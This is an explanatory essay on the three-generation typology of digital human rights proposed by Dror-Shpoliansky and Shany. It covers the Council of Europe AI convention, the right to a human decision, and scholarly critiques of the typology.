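She considered the treaty a significant milestone. Its negotiators, including Israel and the United States, had finished in under three years, and the Council's earlier treaties on cybercrime and data protection had become benchmarks well beyond Europe. She called Article 5 "inventive" because it connects AI directly with threats to democracy, such as disinformation and interference with the courts, but thought it left unclear what states should do about them. She thought the lack of technical detail made the tests for risk vague but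 would keep the treaty from becoming obsolete along with today's systems.

Much of her criticism concerned how the convention treats companies. States must apply it to public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. For other firms, states need only "address the risks and impacts" by measures they choose, and file a declaration explaining how they will do so. She reported that this was highly controversial in the negotiations, where many argued that sparing companies would defeat the treaty's purpose. She doubted that a treaty that binds private firms so weakly could cover the whole life of an AI system, from design to monitoring, as its drafters intended.

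The convention also exempts national security, national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. She read the national security exemption fairly narrowly. Ordinary law enforcement remains covered, so the convention would probably apply to facial recognition and to software that predicts reoffending.

She was surprised that the treaty contains no explicit right to a human decision-maker. She thought the drafters had reason to include one, because they had recognised a "significant imbalance" in who understands and controls information about AI systems. The treaty gives people a right to complain to an authority and, where a system significantly affects human rights, to contest decisions based on it. Safeguards may include human review before or after the decision.

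The blueprint she and Cahane had reviewed a year earlier offered more on this point, but it was not legally binding. Governments may find it easier to promise a human alternative when nobody can enforce the promise.

Dror-Shpoliansky returned to the argument of the 2021 article when she discussed Article 4, which requires states to keep AI consistent with their existing human rights obligations. The drafters stated that they did not intend to create new rights, and she compared this with the UN's position that the same rights apply online and offline. She objected more mildly than in 2021, writing only that new rights "might be necessary" to protect the particular interests AI endangers, and she gave the drafters credit for expecting states to adapt existing rights. In her typology, the drafters accepted reinterpretation but declined to add new rights or put direct duties on companies.

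Israel had signed the convention by late October 2024, according to Ravia and Hammer's *Israel Signs International Treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024). Signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty's obligations. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. According to eucrim's *Spotlight Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU will join as a single party in place of its 27 member states. The EU is not a member of the Council, so the three ratifications would have to come from the 19 members outside the EU, such as Norway or the United Kingdom.

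## How has the typology been used and criticised?

The Hebrew University's page listed 38 Scopus citations for *It's the End of the (Offline) World as We Know It* in October 2026. These show that other scholars know the article, but not how many accept its three-generation typology, because Scopus counts a citation the same way whether the writer adopts an idea, rejects it or mentions it in passing. Scopus also counts self-citations, and Shany has cited the article in several later works.

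Some scholars use the paper mainly for its criticism of the UN. Crnić Grotić and colleagues, for example, present Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany as doubting the "same rights" formula, a doubt one can share without supporting any new rights. The typology itself has been used most in Shany's own research.

### A research project on the three generations

Shany's project Three Generations of Digital Human Rights (3GDR) is named after the typology. It won funding in the European Research Council's 2021 competition for advanced grants, which go to established researchers and are usually worth up to €2.5 million. The five-year project began in January 2023, so it should end in late 2027.

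According to CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, the Three Generations of Digital Human Rights project covers the three generations and protection from outside human rights law. Such protection includes platforms' own community standards and "rights by design", the subject of Dror-Shpoliansky's 2022 talk. If these measures protect people well enough, there is less need for new rights. The team also planned to interview stakeholders about whether they see digital human rights as effective and legitimate. The interviews would be useful evidence because the case for new rights has so far rested mostly on legal reasoning. No title on the project's publications page clearly refers to them yet.

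The project's progress report for January 2023 to June 2025, also on CORDIS, lists the three generations framework among its breakthroughs, although Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany had published it before the grant began. The report treats extending old rights and creating new ones as two strategies that lawmakers may have to choose between. A lawyer cannot use the typology to decide which strategy suits a particular problem, such as the automated refusal of benefits. Much of Shany's later writing deals with that choice.

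The publications page also gives some idea of which parts of the typology have led to further work. Members of the team have written about Internet shutdowns, spyware exports, autonomous weapons and Facebook's moderation in Ethiopia, and Shany published an article in 2025 on the human rights obligations of big technology companies. No title listed there concerns rights for online persons, so that idea seems to have had little follow-up.

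### Shany's later work

Shany wrote all the works in this part without Dror-Shpoliansky. In *Digital rights and the outer limits of international human rights law* (2023), he extended their argument by showing that human rights law was already changing in ways that help digital rights. In 2014, for example, the UN Human Rights Committee told the United States that its surveillance must respect privacy regardless of the target's nationality or where they live. In 2017, it criticised Italy because companies there had allegedly sold surveillance equipment to abusive governments. Shany sat on the committee in both years, so he was partly describing his colleagues' work.

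These examples make direct duties on companies less urgent, since a state may already have to control what its companies do abroad, although this is hard with global technology firms. Shany worried that governments would resist the wider changes, citing a proposed British Bill of Rights meant to limit the effect of European rulings on overseas military operations and on states' duties to take active steps. The British government dropped the bill in June 2023, a month after his article appeared, but his general worry remains reasonable.

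In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) examined how lawmakers had justified new human rights and found three elements: moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. He called these criteria "mostly descriptive". They may help predict which rights will win recognition, but they don't show which rights deserve it. In his 2019 editorial he had been more ambitious, looking for conditions that could justify a digital right.

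Shany applied the criteria to the right to a human decision in a December 2023 post for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI. Although the right is new to human rights law, France restricted automated decisions in a 1978 law, and the EU followed in 1995. China's 2021 data protection law and an African Union convention in force since June 2023 also contain versions of it. Lawmakers have also made moral arguments for the right, such as that an algorithm lacks empathy. The right did less well on political support, because its proponents had seldom claimed that many different nations wanted it. Shany expected this to change and concluded that the right was "well on its way" to recognition.

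That forecast looks somewhat optimistic. Most of the laws he listed protect personal data or consumers and aren't presented as creating human rights. They also differ on whether the right is a ban on certain decisions, a chance to opt out or only an appeal. Five months after his post, the Council of Europe adopted its AI convention without an explicit right to a human decision.

### How far old treaties can stretch

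Shany's 2025 article, *How far can you go?*, qualifies the 2021 typology more than anything else he has written. The typology includes the "radical reinterpretation" of existing rights, and in the later article Shany asks when reinterpretation becomes too radical. He considers a treaty's words, what its drafters intended, and what the states that joined it can legitimately expect. An interpretation that strains all three starts to look like new law that no state agreed to.

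Freedom of expression is easy to extend to new technology. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects expression through "any other media", so its drafters clearly expected new forms of communication. Privacy is much harder to extend because courts and UN committees have already applied it to air pollution, forced evictions, reputation, sexual choices and personal data. Shany calls the result a "mega-human right", a single right that covers so many things that people can no longer tell what it requires. It is also nearly impossible for one UN expert on privacy to monitor all of this.

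He therefore suggests asking whether an interpretation protects an old need under new conditions or a completely new need. A person who posts her opinions online has much the same need as somebody who printed them in 1966, while a person who wants to know how an algorithm scored her probably has a new one. This partly clarifies the difference between reinterpreted and new rights, which was blurry in his earlier work. The test is still imprecise, because a lawyer can make nearly any new need look old by describing it generally enough. The person scored by the algorithm could say that she wants fair treatment from powerful institutions, which people wanted long before computers.

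The SCHUFA case on credit scores is one of Shany's examples. Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the court, connected the protection against automated decisions with the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The judges did not mention the Charter. Shany suggests that they may have doubted whether it covered this protection. They may also not have needed it, since the GDPR was enough to decide the case.

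The article also broadens the new rights. Shany now treats the right to a human decision as part of a wider right to algorithmic fairness and transparency. He places the right to be forgotten within informational self-determination, which he now also calls "digital self-determination". He repeats the 2021 article's comparison of Internet access to the "right to have rights", the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's phrase for the community membership people need before they can claim anything else.

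However, broader rights may bring back the problem he sees in privacy. The right to algorithmic fairness and transparency covers dignity, participation in decisions, discrimination and the explanation of results, and these can conflict. A fully transparent program may still be unfair, and a person may get a human decision with no explanation.

Shany concludes that old treaties can probably cover some aspects of Internet access, the right to be forgotten and the right to a human decision, but not the wider rights behind them. For those, he would start with "soft law", such as declarations, guidelines and other texts that don't bind states. Later in 2025, he proposed such a text for AI, with seven principles, in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*. He surveyed problems such as data protection, bias, manipulation and accountability, and thought that a detailed list of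 standards would also help companies, some of which have only very general human rights policies.

With the AI bill, Shany moved from classifying rights to planning a document that governments and companies could use. He also became more cautious, since soft law would delay the direct legal duties for companies that the typology includes. The white paper raises a further difficulty for the right to a human decision, which is that people may have good reason to demand AI where it does better than humans, for example under the right to the highest attainable standard of health. If a program diagnosed a disease more reliably than any doctor, a ban on automated diagnosis would harm patients, whereas a right to opt out would let each patient choose.

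### Are the existing rights enough?

In *The Rights We Have Are Always On*, a study for the Austrian foreign ministry, Kettemann and Böck (2024) argue that human rights law needs no new rights. They do not discuss the 2021 article, but they reject one of its main proposals. They go through the established rights in turn and try to show that each can deal with its digital problems.

Kettemann and Böck argue, for instance, that a weapon that selects and kills people without human judgement kills arbitrarily, which the right to life already forbids. They also discuss the Dutch tax authorities, who for years used an AI system that discriminated by nationality to reclaim child benefits, especially from migrant families. The ban on discrimination already covered this, so the missing safeguard was oversight of the system. The example supports their argument well because nationality is a familiar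 ground of discrimination. It would support the argument less if the system had relied on a trait that discrimination law doesn't cover.

For cases like that, Kettemann and Böck turn to human dignity. They think officials probably violate a person's dignity if they use AI to predict whether she will reoffend and no longer consider her individual situation. This is close to a right to a human decision, but it is based on an older concept. They acknowledge that dignity has no agreed meaning, which they see as a chance to develop a conception of it for the digital age. Shany's 2025 article points to a danger in this approach, since people are more likely to accuse judges of inventing law when those judges rely on a very abstract value to reach a new result.

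Kettemann and Böck fear that new rights could complicate the law and dilute existing protection. They say little about how, but Shany describes two ways this could happen. Governments that reopen human rights standards for negotiation may agree on lower ones, and a campaign for new rights may suggest that the old ones don't apply online. He answers that, paradoxically, the harder it becomes to conclude new treaties, the more people insist that nobody needs them, which makes new treaties harder still. This may explain why that view is popular, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

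The two sides are closer on Internet access. Kettemann and Böck accept a right to it, which they call "fairly new", but they say it grew out of existing rights. They also think states must provide the necessary infrastructure, which would help the village that no company wants to connect. Shany's complaint that freedom of expression is too narrow a basis applies only partly to them, because they also mention German law, which derives access from the right to a minimum standard of living.

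They also want existing rights to apply between private parties, so that large platforms would have human rights responsibilities. Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany want much the same when they propose new duty holders. The main disagreement is therefore about new rights, and it is partly tactical. A person refused a benefit today can use an existing right immediately, while a new right might take decades to reach her country's courts.

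### Offline standards for an online world

Mart Susi, a law professor at Tallinn University, objects to the UN's formula for a different reason. In *The Distorted Image*, Susi (2024) describes human rights online as "distorted versions" of those offline. His "non-coherence theory" holds that the two match as general principles but differ in the details. Crnić Grotić and four colleagues, including Susi, tested this theory on education, non-discrimination, freedom of expression and privacy. Everyone has a right to education, for example, but a child without an internet connection cannot attend an online class, and parents find it harder to follow what their children learn online. They concluded that rights online and offline are both the same and not the same.

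The theory supports Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany's criticism of normative equivalency, but it also complicates their remedy. A lawyer who calls an old right inadequate online is usually judging it by the standard of offline protection. Susi compares this with an animal rights lawyer who interprets other species' behaviour as if they were human. The offline standard may be a poor fit for online privacy. In *Adapting Human Rights to a Digital World*, Pajuste (2025) summarises Susi's more recent work and notes that privacy online often involves a wish *not* to be left alone. Someone who joins a social network to attract attention may have little use for a rule that keeps strangers away, but may care a great deal about what they see.

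Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany have a fairly good reply, because in describing a new human condition they are already warning against offline assumptions. The objection is also weaker against entirely new rights, since Crnić Grotić and colleagues accept that non-coherence disappears when a digital right has no offline counterpart to distort. But someone still has to decide which online needs deserve a right, and will probably bring offline ideas to that decision.

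Susi has also described the 2021 article as a narrow version of his own view, one that covers new rights but leaves out established ones such as privacy. This seems unfair, since reinterpreted rights make up a third of the typology and Shany uses privacy as a main example. The disagreement about what has happened to privacy is more substantial. Crnić Grotić and colleagues think it is obviously much narrower online, while Shany thinks it has grown to cover nearly all identifiable information. Both could be right if the law now covers more data while people have less privacy in practice.

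### Will governments accept new rights?

Crnić Grotić and colleagues see general international agreement that life online is not different enough to require entirely new rights. The record of treaty-making supports this view. Shany notes that states concluded their last major global human rights treaty, on enforced disappearance, in 2006, and that they have not added a protocol listing digital human rights to any major regional treaty.

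His hope for soft law has a precedent in the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, which the UN General Assembly recognised in 2022 in a non-binding resolution, by 161 votes to none. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice called such an environment a precondition for many other human rights, an argument very close to the one for Internet access. But the environmental right had decades of support in national constitutions and regional treaties before the 2022 vote, and the UN has given no comparable recognition to a right to Internet access or a right to a human decision.

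Wolfgang Benedek, an Austrian expert on human rights and the Internet, considers non-binding approaches insufficient and calls for binding international commitments, according to Pajuste, who edited the book in which his chapter appears. Benedek is probably right that voluntary standards do little against an unwilling government or company. Shany would answer that no binding treaty is available at the moment, and that a declaration might help create support for one.

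### A rival way of sorting digital rights

The three generations have not become the field's standard vocabulary. Pleskach (2025) found in *Theoretical grounds for defining the criteria to distinguish between digital and traditional human rights* that legal scholars still lacked a unified standard for digital rights. Pleskach cites Shany's post on the right to a human decision, but not the 2021 article.

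Pleskach distinguishes digital from traditional rights by the context in which they emerge, the parties involved, how the law regulates them and what they protect. In Pleskach's account, most digital rights come from private-law relations, such as a user's contract with a platform, and involve companies or algorithmic systems as well as states. Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany put companies' duties in a separate generation, whereas Pleskach treats the involvement of companies or algorithmic systems as an ordinary feature of digital rights.

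The comparison shows a weakness in the typology, which is that one claim can belong to two generations. Reinterpreted and new rights differ in what they protect, whereas the remaining generation concerns who holds a right and who must respect it. For example, if a bank's customer had a human right to have a person decide on her loan, and the bank itself had a duty to respect that right, she would have a new right against a new duty holder. It might be clearer to ask separately, for every digital right, what it protects and who holds it and must respect it.
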